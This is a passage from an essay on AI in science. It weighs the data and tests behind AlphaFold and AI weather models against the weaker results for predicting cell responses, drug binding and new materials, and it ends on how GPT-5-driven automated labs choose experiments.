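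Google's products suggest that general and specialised models will be used together. Pulse 2.0's *Google Reveals Gemini For Science* reports that the company expects general agents, rather than specialised models, to bring the next wave of discoveries. Yet the agents in Google's *Gemini for Science* connect to more than 30 life-science databases and tools, including the AlphaFold Database and AlphaGenome, a specialised predictor for DNA. Scientists may well end up working through a general agent, but it will still get many of its numbers from specialised predictors.

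### The version of the premise that survives

The 2026 results suggest that not every field needs its own language model. When the relevant knowledge is in published text, the strongest general models usually have it already, and a laboratory that adapts an older model may end up with a worse one than it could have bought. BloombergGPT was an early example of this.

The premise is more defensible in a narrower form. A larger general model will not close the gap in a field unless it has access to the field's data, whether through training, documents or a specialised predictor, or can check its own answers and learn from them. Mathematics meets the second condition. In the biology tasks, models met neither condition and did not close the gap. They are likely to have the same problem in factories, whose records are private. Even this narrower claim is provisional, because a larger model can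 learn more from the same data, so the amount of groundwork a field needs may shrink with each generation.

The narrower version also doesn't imply that progress must be slow. Adapting a model to existing papers is a modest engineering project. The fusion researchers face a harder problem, because their experiments are expensive and infrequent, the records are often described inconsistently, and journals publish successes far more readily than failed experiments. A model trained on that literature learns little about what didn't work, and a larger model will have the same gap until somebody releases the missing results or runs the experiments again.

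## The data and tests behind AlphaFold and AI weather forecasting

The third premise in the case for gradual progress is that foundational work closes the gap between what models can do and what a field needs. Supporters of this premise often cite the protein predictor AlphaFold 2 and the AI models that now forecast the weather. Both depended on decades of groundwork, but once that groundwork existed, the models took only a few years to develop, which counts against expecting progress to be gradual.

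### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts the position of every atom except the hydrogens from the order of the amino acids. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the network takes about a minute on one graphics chip for a chain of 384 amino acids.

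Much of the information comes from evolution. Related proteins in different species usually have similar shapes, even where their amino acids differ. Suppose the 20th and 75th amino acids touch in the folded protein, with a large one fitting against a small one. If a mutation makes the small one bigger, the protein may stop working unless the large one shrinks too, so species with only one of the two changes are rare. Across thousands of related sequences, positions 20 and 75 therefore tend to change together, which suggests that they touch even though they are 55 places apart in the chain. *Starting at Go* calls this idea one of the foundations of modern structure prediction.

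AlphaFold 2 uses the clue as follows.

1. Software searches databases for related sequences and lines them up in a table, with one row per sequence and one column per position.
2. The network builds a second table, with an entry for every pair of amino acids that represents how the two are placed relative to each other. It passes information back and forth between the tables through 48 blocks of calculation.
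3. The pairs have to fit together in one shape. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The network therefore updates each pair using the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to.
4. Another part of the network turns the pairs into positions in space. The result goes through the whole network again several times, and the network estimates how reliable each part of the shape is.

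DeepMind's researchers designed the triangle step by hand, the kind of built-in knowledge that Sutton's bitter lesson warns against. Naef and Bronstein (2026) report in *Black-box data* that AlphaFold 3 dropped much of this specialized geometry. But AlphaFold 3 still uses related sequences and triangles, and models without one or both perform significantly worse, so the lesson has held only partly for proteins so far.

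### Fifty years of protein structures

AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures scientists have worked out by experiment. The archive opened in 1971 with seven structures and at first sent out its data on magnetic tape. It reached 10,000 structures in 1999, 100,000 in 2014 and about 230,000 by January 2025, and it now receives some 20,000 a year. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at more than 260,000 in September 2026.

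Sharing structures was voluntary at first. In the 1980s the biochemist Fred Richards and colleagues petitioned for journals to publish a structure only if the researchers had deposited it in the archive. The International Union of Crystallography issued guidelines in 1989, and most journals eventually adopted the rule. Since 2008 crystallographers have also had to deposit the measurements behind each structure, so that the archive's staff can check the structure against them. The data are uniform because people spent decades agreeing on rules and enforcing them.

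The archive's cost is less certain than its size. Naef and Bronstein estimate it at up to $50 billion, or about $190,000 for each of 260,000 structures. They cite a Rutgers news page, *Protein Data Bank Marks 50 Years Helping to Unlock Mysteries*, but according to that page, the US National Institutes of Health spent more than $5 billion on research that produced over 50,000 structures, which is about $100,000 each. At that price, the whole archive would have cost about $26 billion.

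Two other estimates are closer to the lower figure. In 2023, the estimated cost of replacing the 214,070 structures then in the archive was $21 billion, or $98,000 each, though this may be based on the same average. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* gives about $70,000 per structure for high-throughput methods, which would put the cost of replacing today's archive at $18 billion. The $50 billion figure could be right if it includes shared instruments such as synchrotrons, but the evidence better supports roughly $20 billion to $25 billion.

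Nearly all of this money went on experiments. In 2023, checking and archiving a new structure cost about $420, less than half a percent of the cost of producing it, and keeping it cost about $10 a year. A field that has already done its experiments could therefore organise the results for a tiny fraction of what the experiments cost, if the owners of the results agreed to share them.

AlphaFold 2 also needed far more protein sequences than structures. The sequences came from a different field, and most of the people who collected them were not trying to predict protein structures. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and about $1,000 by 2019. As sequencing got cheaper, biologists read the DNA of many more organisms, including microbes in soil and seawater that nobody had grown in a laboratory. One database that AlphaFold 2 searches has 2.2 billion protein sequences, grouped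 into 66 million families.

### A blind contest

Structure prediction also had a test the whole field trusted. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) have collected structures that laboratories recently solved but have not yet published. Competitors receive only the amino acid sequences and submit predictions, so they can't tune their methods to the answers.

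A standard CASP score is the global distance test. Assessors lay the prediction over the experimental structure and measure what share of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place. The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with shares of 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% would score about 84.

The best score in 2018 was 65.7, and AlphaFold 2 averaged 85.1 in 2020, according to *Exploiting Structural Modelling Tools to Explore Host-Translocated Effector Proteins*. *Deep Learning-Based Advances in Protein Structure Prediction* gives AlphaFold 2's median score as 92.4, so a minority of poor predictions pulled the average down. AlphaFold 2's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best team.

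CASP14 covered only 87 protein domains (parts of a protein that fold separately), so Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold 2 on structures released after its training data ended. Across 3,144 protein chains without a close match in the training data, the typical error was 1.46 ångströms. This test used whole chains, which are harder to predict accurately than single domains.

### Learning from reconstructed weather

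A conventional weather forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and uses the equations of physics to calculate what happens next. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites measure only part of that state. To fill in the rest, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) combines the latest observations with a short forecast made a few hours earlier and looks for the atmospheric state that best fits both (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026).

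Forecasters have kept these estimates for decades, but they changed their software many times, so a shift in the record could come from an upgrade rather than the weather. A reanalysis avoids this by reprocessing the old observations with a single modern system. This produces a complete and fairly consistent history of the atmosphere, including places where nobody was measuring. Changes in the instruments still cause some inconsistencies.

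Most AI weather models are trained on ECMWF's ERA5 reanalysis, which describes the atmosphere every hour on a grid of about 30 kilometres. Its successor, ERA6, will cover more than 75 years, but the first part, from 2007 onwards, is not due until late 2027, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026).

Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained their model GraphCast on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. The data consisted of about 57,000 snapshots of the planet, six hours apart, each with 227 values at about a million points. GraphCast uses the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier to predict the state six hours ahead, without programmed equations of fluid motion. It then uses its prediction as the new current state, and repeats the process to produce a ten-day forecast in 40 steps.

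Lam and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, each a combination of quantity, altitude and time ahead. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip. DeepMind compared this with hours on a supercomputer with hundreds of machines. The comparison leaves out the computing needed to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, because GraphCast took that estimate from a conventional system.

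The scores also somewhat overstate how useful GraphCast's forecasts are. Its training penalised the square of each error, so large misses counted much more than small ones. If a storm might take either of two tracks, the safest prediction under that rule is a weak storm spread across both. Newer AI models reduce the problem by producing many separate forecasts. Rare events are another weakness. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that ECMWF's physics-based model still did better than GraphCast and several other AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, where the training data contain nothing as extreme.

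### AI forecasts in daily use

ECMWF began using its own AI model, AIFS, for regular forecasts in February 2025. It said AIFS was up to 20% more accurate than the physics-based model on some measures and used about a thousand times less energy to make a forecast. The US weather service followed in December 2025 with a model partly based on GraphCast. The new model makes a 16-day forecast with 0.3% of the computing that the service's conventional global model needs. Its first version predicted the tracks of tropical storms better than the conventional model did, but was worse at predicting their strength.

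Weather services still run their physics-based models alongside the AI models. They can compare the two continuously because they can soon check each forecast against the actual weather. Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* scores both kinds of forecast every day. The newest AI models forecast further ahead, and ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), published on 4 December, introduces experimental forecasts for up to six weeks.

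AI is already in routine use for ordinary forecasts a few days ahead, and is often more accurate than the competing method. This part of meteorology has progressed rapidly, judged by how reliably AI works on new cases.

### What the two fields had in common

AlphaFold and AI weather models both had well-defined targets. A chain of amino acids usually has one main shape, and the atmosphere will have only one state at noon tomorrow. Naef and Bronstein point out that in much of biology, researchers haven't settled what question the data should answer. For example, there is no agreed answer to "Is this cell healthy?" that a network could learn.

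The data were also broad and uniformly recorded. The Protein Data Bank covers many of the shapes found in nature, and a reanalysis covers the whole globe in every season. Size alone would not have been enough, because a network trained on a million structures of one protein would learn little about the others.

Trusted ways of scoring predictions also helped. Ewan Birney, former director of the European Bioinformatics Institute, considers CASP, the blind contest in protein structure prediction, as essential to AlphaFold as the open data and the AI talent (Birney, in *AlphaFold*). Such a contest lets researchers see which ideas work, and it gives an outside company a reason to enter a field where it has no reputation. Weather centres had been comparing forecasts for decades before AI arrived. One shared archive for these comparisons turned 20 in October, according to ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20*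 (2026).

The data also had to contain regularities that a model could learn. Natural proteins reuse a limited set of folds. Naef and Bronstein cite a search of the structures AlphaFold 2 predicted for known protein sequences, which found only one new fold. Either nature has few others, or the model can't produce shapes unlike those it has seen. Air follows the same physics over Kenya as over Canada, so each snapshot of the atmosphere amounts to a million local examples of how weather develops.

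### Slow groundwork, sudden results

An optimist can accept all of this and still reject the forecast of gradual progress, because the models advanced quickly once the data existed. The protein data took decades to collect, but DeepMind went from its first AlphaFold, which won CASP in 2018, to the far more accurate second version in two years. The final network trained in about 11 days. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* reports that by July 2021 David Baker's laboratory had a network whose accuracy approached AlphaFold 2's, after starting from what DeepMind presented at the CASP conference a few months earlier. In weather forecasting, ERA5's record back to 1979 became available in 2019, and AIFS was in daily use six years later.

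CASP scores on the hardest proteins hardly improved in the decade before 2016. Anyone extending that trend would have predicted many more years of slow progress and been badly wrong. A field can appear to make little progress while the conditions for a breakthrough accumulate, so a forecast should depend on how much groundwork is left rather than how long all of it takes.

The first 100,000 structures took 43 years, but at the current rate the same number would take five. Much of the original delay arose because instruments were slow and nobody was collecting structures to train a network. A project designed for that purpose today would take less than half a century, but at $100,000 per structure, 100,000 structures would cost $10 billion.

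A lack of protein structures was probably not the only thing that delayed AlphaFold. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues, who built an open copy of AlphaFold 2, reported in *Nature Methods* in 2024 that it lost little accuracy when they trained it on only 10,000 protein chains. The Protein Data Bank held that many structures in 1999, some 20 years before AlphaFold 2. Those structures were less varied than a random sample from the modern archive, so a model trained on them might have been less accurate. But protein sequences were also scarce at the time, computers were too slow, and nobody had invented the type of network that AlphaFold 2 uses. A field may therefore have to wait for new methods even after it has assembled its data.

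### The trouble with arguing from successes

AlphaFold and GraphCast are famous because they worked, so they are a biased sample. Suppose 20 fields had a clear target, good data and a trusted score, and AI transformed five of them. A survey of the five successes would show that they all met these conditions, but it would miss the 15 other fields that also met them. A field that met the conditions would have had only a one-in-four chance of being transformed.

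Earthquake prediction may be one of these less visible cases. Seismologists have decades of recordings from around the world and a clear target to predict: the time, place and size of an earthquake. Since 2007, an international project has tested forecasts against earthquakes that occur after the forecasts are made. By the mid-2020s, this had produced useful statistical forecasts, for instance of aftershocks, but no reliable way to predict individual large earthquakes. Funding the data and the tests would therefore not have been enough to produce an equivalent of AlphaFold, perhaps because the warning signs don't exist or because instruments don't record them.

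Successes are also weak evidence that the groundwork was necessary, because they don't show what would have happened without it. Jumper and colleagues made that comparison for AlphaFold 2 by keeping the model the same and changing the data. Accuracy fell substantially when a protein had fewer than about 30 known relatives, but going beyond about 100 made little difference. Removing either of two large databases, which contain many sequences from environmental samples such as soil and seawater, lowered the average CASP score by less than one point. Removing both lowered it by 6.1 points, and a few proteins that depended heavily on this earlier sequencing lost more than 20.

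The model's own predictions also made up for some missing data. Jumper and colleagues had an early version predict the shapes of about 350,000 proteins with no known structure, then trained the final version on the most confident predictions along with the real structures. This improved accuracy considerably. But the early version had learned from experimental structures, so the method still depended on that earlier experimental work.

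ECMWF is testing whether AI weather forecasting can do without reanalysis. Its prototype, AI-DOP, learns directly from observations and starts each forecast from the latest 30 hours of measurements instead of a physics-based estimate of the atmosphere. It now runs in real time and can produce a forecast within minutes of new data arriving. If it becomes as accurate as AIFS, the decades of work on reanalysis will have been one way to reach AI forecasting, but not a necessary one. AI-DOP would still depend on satellites, balloons, ships and weather stations, and on the system that collects and processes their data every ten minutes.

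## Cells, drug binding and new materials: where good data are missing

AI has helped protein and weather researchers more than it has helped those who want to predict how a cell will react, how a drug will bind or which new materials chemists can make. The latter lack the clear target, the broad data or the trusted score that protein and weather researchers had. If the third premise is right, this missing groundwork should explain the difference, and supplying it should improve the predictions.

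### How a cell responds when one gene changes

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, so biologists can measure how active each gene is by counting RNA molecules. To learn what a gene does, they change its activity, for example by reducing it in a knockdown, and see how other genes respond. A prediction model receives the name of the altered gene and the normal state of the cell, and must predict the new activity of thousands of other genes.

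A reliable model of cells would replace a huge number of experiments. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which behave differently in different types of cell, and some cells can't be grown outside the body. Because drugs work by disturbing cells, the model might also weed out some of the roughly 90% of drug candidates that fail in clinical trials.

Several groups have built foundation models of the cell, large networks trained on RNA counts from millions of cells, most of them undisturbed. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five of these and two other deep networks with very simple rules. In one data set, experimenters had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time, and of 124 pairs of genes together, in leukaemia cells. The models trained on the results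 for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects for the other 62 pairs.

The best simple rule was to add the two genes' separate effects. If turning up gene A raises a third gene's activity by 1 unit on a logarithmic scale and turning up gene B raises it by 0.5, the rule predicts a rise of 1.5 when both are turned up. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this rule.

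The deep models were no better than a rule that always predicts no change at finding pairs of genes that have a surprising effect together, although they should have had an advantage there because addition can't predict such effects. For single genes that were not altered in the training data, no deep model consistently beat the average response to the genes that were. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025), Wong, Hill and Moccia of Pfizer also reported a simple method that beat the best deep models. Ahlmann-Eltze's team used only four data sets, all from cancer cells, but the models' developers had chosen the same data sets for their own tests.

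### Why the average scores well

The invented numbers below show how an average can score better than a more informative prediction. They give the change in activity of four genes after each of three knockdowns. Knockdowns A and B are in the training data, and the task is to predict the changes after C.

| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured after A | +5 | −4 | +1 | 0 |
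| Measured after B | +3 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Average of A and B | +4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep model's prediction for C | +4 | −4 | +2 | +4 |
| Measured after C | +4 | −3 | 0 | +2 |

Genes 1 and 2 respond to every knockdown, perhaps because they belong to a general stress response. The average gets them nearly right, so its squared errors total only 5 and its correlation with the measured result is 0.96, compared with 9 and 0.93 for the deep model. But only the deep model predicts that gene 4 will respond, which is the one thing that distinguishes C from the other knockdowns. The average can't predict such differences because it is the same whichever gene is knocked down.

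Results on real data are much the same. *Systema* (2025) reports that averages did about as well as established models on ten data sets. In *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (2026), Li, You and colleagues tested 13 methods on 25 data sets. Predictions of every gene's activity after an unfamiliar alteration had a correlation above 0.95 with the measurements for most data sets, largely because most genes hardly change. Identifying the genes that changed most was much harder. PerturbNet, the best method, got 56% of them right on average, and most of the others failed on several data sets.

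### The Arc Institute's contest

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, holds a yearly contest, similar to CASP for protein structures, in which teams predict the results of unpublished knockdown experiments. In 2025 all the experiments used one type of stem cell, and teams could train their models on some of those cells' responses. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models did not consistently beat simple baselines, and that almost all did worse than the baseline on average error across all genes.

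The 2026 contest was harder and closer to practical use. Teams had to predict the effects of 300 gene knockdowns in three unfamiliar cell lines, using data only from undisturbed cells of those lines. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that biologists most need predictions for cells in which experiments are scarce or impossible.

The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399. The runner-up scored 0.3348, and only 0.02 separated second place from seventh, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). Illumina (2026) credits its Billion Cell Atlas, which records responses to altered genes in more than 200 cell lines. But the runners-up, independent researchers Sina Khodaveisi and Navid Bagheri, had no large laboratory and used no ready-made foundation model. They collected 222 public data sets from 128 studies and put much of their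 effort into making them comparable.

Other laboratories had already knocked down nearly all of the 300 genes in other cells, and the top five teams all adjusted those measured responses to the new cells. Xaira Therapeutics, which came third, had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but still combined the model's output with earlier measurements.

The teams' models did not adjust their predictions enough between cell lines. Among the ten best models in the practice round, predictions for the same knockdown in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, whereas the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55. The models also predicted too many effects. A typical knockdown significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. David Burke, who advises Arc on AI, said that the models do not yet add much to real measurements from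 another cell line.

A more encouraging result appeared on 1 December in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026), which describes a language model from Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania that represents each gene as its own token. The team subtracted the average response before training, so the model had to learn what is particular to each alteration and cell. Repeated experiments never agree perfectly, which limits how well any model can score. Across 32 tests, CellGemma captured 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model with similarly broad coverage.

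The team then used CellGemma to search 15,000 compounds for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein called GPNMB, which engineered immune cells can target. In laboratory tests, some of the chosen compounds increased GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, though the effects varied between cell lines. The 2025 finding that deep models could not beat simple averages is now out of date, at least on tests run by CellGemma's developers. But CellGemma still fails to predict about half of what a model could learn to predict.

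### Where a drug binds

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how a protein fits together with other molecules, such as DNA or a drug. For a drug, it predicts the pose, meaning where on the protein the drug sits and how it is oriented. The pose alone does not show how tightly the drug binds.

The conventional method, docking, tries many poses of a molecule in a known protein structure and scores each with an approximate formula for the forces between atoms. AlphaFold 3's developers reported in *Nature* in 2024 that the model placed about 76% of drug-like molecules within 2 ångströms of the right position, compared with 52% for the docking program Vina. Vina had the advantage of starting from the protein's measured structure.

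In 2025 Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and several similar models on about 2,600 complexes published after the models' training data ended. Accuracy fell sharply as the complexes became less similar to those in the training data. The evolutionary evidence that helps predict protein shapes isn't available for predicting how a drug binds, because a drug has no relatives in other species whose changes could show which atoms touch.

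The training data are also lopsided because researchers mostly determine the structures that drug projects need. Naef and Bronstein cite a survey of 11,016 high-quality structures of proteins with small molecules attached. The proteins belonged to more than 500 families, but ten families accounted for over 45% of the structures.

In another test, researchers altered the protein CDK2 in ways that should have stopped it from binding ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They first replaced every amino acid in ATP's binding pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed the parts that hold ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still put the ATP exactly where it had been. The researchers then filled the pocket with bulky amino acids, and the models still put ATP there, though its atoms now overlapped with the protein's. The protein researcher couteiral,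 who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, cites these results in the essay *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* as evidence that the models lack basic physics.

The test is somewhat artificial, because these models have to put the molecule somewhere and nobody designs drugs for a pocket made of glycine. But couteiral also gives an example from real drug development. Two versions of doramapimod, a failed drug for inflammatory disease, differ by a single methyl group (one carbon atom and three hydrogens), yet one is 250 times as potent as the other. Physics-based methods can estimate this difference fairly well, whereas models like AlphaFold 3 can't even predict how the pose changes. Chemists routinely make small changes like this to improve a drug.

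Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, has since released results for a newer system, IsoDDE. According to couteiral, it is roughly twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the complexes least like the training data. Isomorphic has published few details, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain comes from a better model and how much from private data. Another recent model, Boltz-2, uses physical rules to steer predictions away from impossible structures. This reduces overlaps between atoms, but the model still puts molecules into the glycine pocket.

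A British project called OpenBind is trying to supply the missing data. At full scale, it plans to measure the structures and binding strengths of about 2,000 new complexes a week. At that rate, it would collect 11,016 structures in less than six weeks. How much this helps will depend on which proteins it covers, because thousands of new drugs bound to the same ten families would still leave out most of the missing data.

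### A target without one fixed shape

The protein c-Myc helps to drive many human cancers, so drug developers want to know its structure. Al-Lazikani (2026), in *Data science*, reports that the AlphaFold 3 server can't predict it, and attributes this to a lack of experimental data. Al-Lazikani, who works on drug discovery at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, also estimates that researchers have tested compounds against only a quarter of human proteins.

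But c-Myc has a more basic problem than a shortage of data, because most of the protein has no single stable shape when it is alone. Researchers have determined the structure of the part that folds when c-Myc joins a partner protein called MAX, but much of the rest keeps moving. Crystallography, which produced most of the structures in the Protein Data Bank, works best on molecules that all hold the same shape. Adding more crystal structures to a model's training data would therefore do little to help it with a protein that has no stable shape.

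A useful prediction for c-Myc would give the shapes the protein takes, how often it takes each one, and which ones a drug could bind. Researchers have tried to predict these shapes with AlphaFold-like models and simulations of moving atoms. couteiral sees no real progress, partly because the field has no good reference data for testing such predictions. The groundwork for c-Myc therefore includes new ways to measure a moving protein and an agreed way to score predictions about it.

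### Predicted crystals and real materials

In materials science, AI developers had plenty of data for predicting whether a crystal is stable, but stability is only part of what makes a material useful. In November 2023, Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that their network GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. They expected 381,000 of them to be stable, compared with about 48,000 stable crystals known before.

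A crystal is stable in this sense if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by forming a mixture of other known compounds. The simple way to find candidates is to take a known crystal, swap one element for a similar one and calculate the energy with an approximate form of quantum mechanics. These calculations are slow, so Merchant's team trained GNoME to estimate the energy and ran the full calculation only on promising candidates. By the end, the full calculation found that more than 80% of the structures GNoME selected were stable, compared with about 1% in earlier searches.

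The stability calculation describes a perfect crystal at absolute zero, but a chemist has to make the material from real ingredients in a furnace, where another compound may form first and use them up. A material also doesn't have to be the most stable form to last, since diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure and still lasts for billions of years. A material that can be made must still do something useful, such as conduct ions in a battery, at a price somebody will pay.

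The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, seemed to show that robots could make materials that had only been predicted. In a paper published alongside GNoME's, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds, most of them new. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from the way they scattered X-rays.

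Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results in *PRX Energy* in 2024 and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. The most common problem was disorder. If a crystal contains two similar metals, the calculation gives each its own fixed places, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, but in a real crystal the metals may be scattered at random over all the squares. The disordered crystal is a different material, often one that chemists already know. Leeman's team judged that this probably explained about two thirds of the claimed successes. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, acknowledged that people could analyse the X-ray data better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an automated laboratory could do.

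Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list of compounds in *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of any that were new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which rules out most practical uses.

Microsoft's MatterGen, published in *Nature* in 2025, is closer to what engineers want because it proposes crystals with a requested property. The team made one of them, a tantalum chromium oxide, and its measured stiffness was within 20% of the requested value. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that a disordered form of the compound had already been reported in 1972, so its novelty was again in doubt.

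By 2026, AI developers were also testing whether models could predict the results of real materials experiments. The best scores on FrontierMat, a little over half, suggest that AI can predict a good deal about how materials behave, but not reliably enough to replace experiments. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of GNoME's leaders, had by then left DeepMind and co-founded Periodic Labs, which runs its own experiments to produce training data.

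### Too little data, the wrong measurements or missing theory

In *Drug Discovery AI Has A Ground Truth Problem*, Hudson (2026) argues that the main problem is too little data. Hudson says that no algorithm can extract insight from biology that nobody has measured, and that the missing data are not in journals, health records or drug companies' archives. Hudson runs a company that produces biological data sets, so this is also a sales pitch. The claim about algorithms is too strong, because a model can sometimes predict the effect of something new from measurements of related things. For example, the compounds that worked on the thyroid cancer cells were absent from CellGemma's training data.

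Illumina's win is consistent with a shortage of data but doesn't prove one, because Illumina also used different methods from its rivals. In drug binding, the main shortage is of varied data. The Protein Data Bank has grown by about 70% since 2018, according to couteiral, but many of the new structures are near-duplicates of old ones.

For cells, there is better evidence that researchers have been measuring the wrong thing. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that a simple linear model improved only slightly when given what foundation models had learned from millions of mostly undisturbed cells. Data from altering genes in one other cell line helped much more, and the linear model that used them consistently beat everything else in the comparison. A catalogue of healthy and diseased cells shows which genes tend to be active together, but not which ones cause the others to change.

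RNA counts may be too narrow a measurement even when experimenters alter the genes. *How did we get a regression model to the top*, a blog post by Turbine, a company that competed in Arc's contest, calls them "only a fingerprint" of the cell's hidden state. A cancer researcher usually wants to know whether the cell dies, and RNA gives only indirect evidence of that. Counting RNA also destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after a change. Materials scientists have a similar problem, because their databases contain many calculated energies but few records of failed attempts to make a compound.

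In drug binding, couteiral mainly blames missing physics. Training AlphaFold 2 would cost only about $80,000 at today's prices, and Isomorphic has raised more than $2.5 billion, so neither computing power nor money seems to be the main limit. The essay argues that models have nearly used up the information in evolution and now need to learn how atoms attract and repel each other. One of its two proposed remedies is to collect data on an industrial scale. This explanation is therefore compatible with a shortage of data, since a model might learn the physics it lacks from enough examples of small chemical changes and their effects.

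"Missing theory" also means different things in these fields. Physicists already know the laws that govern how a drug binds, but exact calculations for a whole protein are far too slow, so they still need a fast and accurate approximation. Chemists have no general theory that predicts which compound will form first in a furnace. Biologists have no equations for a cell comparable to those for the atmosphere, and it isn't clear that any exist.

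### Getting more from existing data

Optimists can reply that a better model, or a general one that reasons about biology, would extract more from existing data. CellGemma supports this, since its developers got a better result partly by subtracting the average before training. So does Khodaveisi and Bagheri's second place in Arc's contest, which they achieved with other people's published experiments. A general model might also infer from the literature that a gene is inactive in a certain type of cell, so that turning it down will do little.

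Li and colleagues found that when they altered new genes in a familiar type of cell, the choice of method strongly affected how well the predictions identified the genes that changed. Better modelling can therefore help there without new experiments. In unfamiliar types of cell, the results depended mainly on the cell type, and no method did consistently well.

New experiments could fill that gap for cells that grow in a dish. But some of the cells that matter most in disease die outside the body or change once they leave it. Biologists will have to find out which other cells respond the same way as these, and they can't check the answer directly.

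## Whether AI and automated laboratories can shorten the foundational work

Fields without good data need new measurements, and the speed of that work partly determines how soon AI becomes reliable there. The fourth premise in the case for gradual progress is that this groundwork will take years or decades even with AI's help. AI could shorten it by choosing experiments for robots to run, learning from simulations, recovering data from old records, and producing missing theory or algorithms. All four methods already work on some problems, but they do little to speed up inherently slow experiments or make private results available.

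### How an automated laboratory works

One of the most detailed cases comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a robotic laboratory in Boston. They wanted to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This method produces proteins outside living cells, in a mixture of lysate (the insides of broken-open bacteria), DNA that encodes the protein, and many salts, sugars and other ingredients. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a loop of five steps in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

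1. **Propose.** GPT-5 designs a plate of 384 tiny wells, with 78 different mixtures in four copies each, plus controls. A checking program rejects any design that the machines can't carry out.
2. **Run.** Robots dispense the ingredients, and the plate usually sits at 30°C for 20 hours while the mixtures make protein.
3. **Measure.** The test protein glows green, so an instrument can work out from the brightness how much each well produced.
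4. **Update.** GPT-5 receives the results, compares them with earlier ones and writes a notebook entry about which ingredients seem to matter.
5. **Choose the next experiment.** GPT-5 designs another batch, and the loop starts again.

Many automated laboratories use a statistical model for the last two steps. The model predicts the result of each untested mixture and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The software then picks mixtures that look promising or that would reduce the uncertainty most if tested.

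### What a good choice of experiments saves

Suppose a chemical stops cells from growing once its concentration passes some threshold. A biologist knows that the threshold lies between 0 and 64 units and wants to locate it within one unit. Each test takes 20 hours and shows clearly whether the cells grew. The biologist could test every whole number from 1 to 63, running all 63 tests at once. Testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time, starting at 32, takes only six tests because each result halves the range, but each test has to wait for the one before. Running tests in small batches takes fewer tests than the first method and less time than the second. For example, three simultaneous tests at 16, 32 and 48 cut the range to a quarter.

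| Plan | Rounds | Tests | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | 63 | 20 |
| Seven at a time | 2 | 14 | 40 |
| Three at a time | 3 | 9 | 60 |
| One at a time | 6 | 6 | 120 |

Choosing tests carefully means running fewer of them, which saves materials and money, but it can take longer than running every test at once if the laboratory has enough equipment to do that. Every plan takes at least 20 hours because the cells need that long to grow.

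Ten ingredients at five levels each make almost 10 million mixtures, which would fill about 125,000 of Ginkgo's plates. Nobody can run that many at once, so a search across many ingredients is possible only if the experiments are chosen well.

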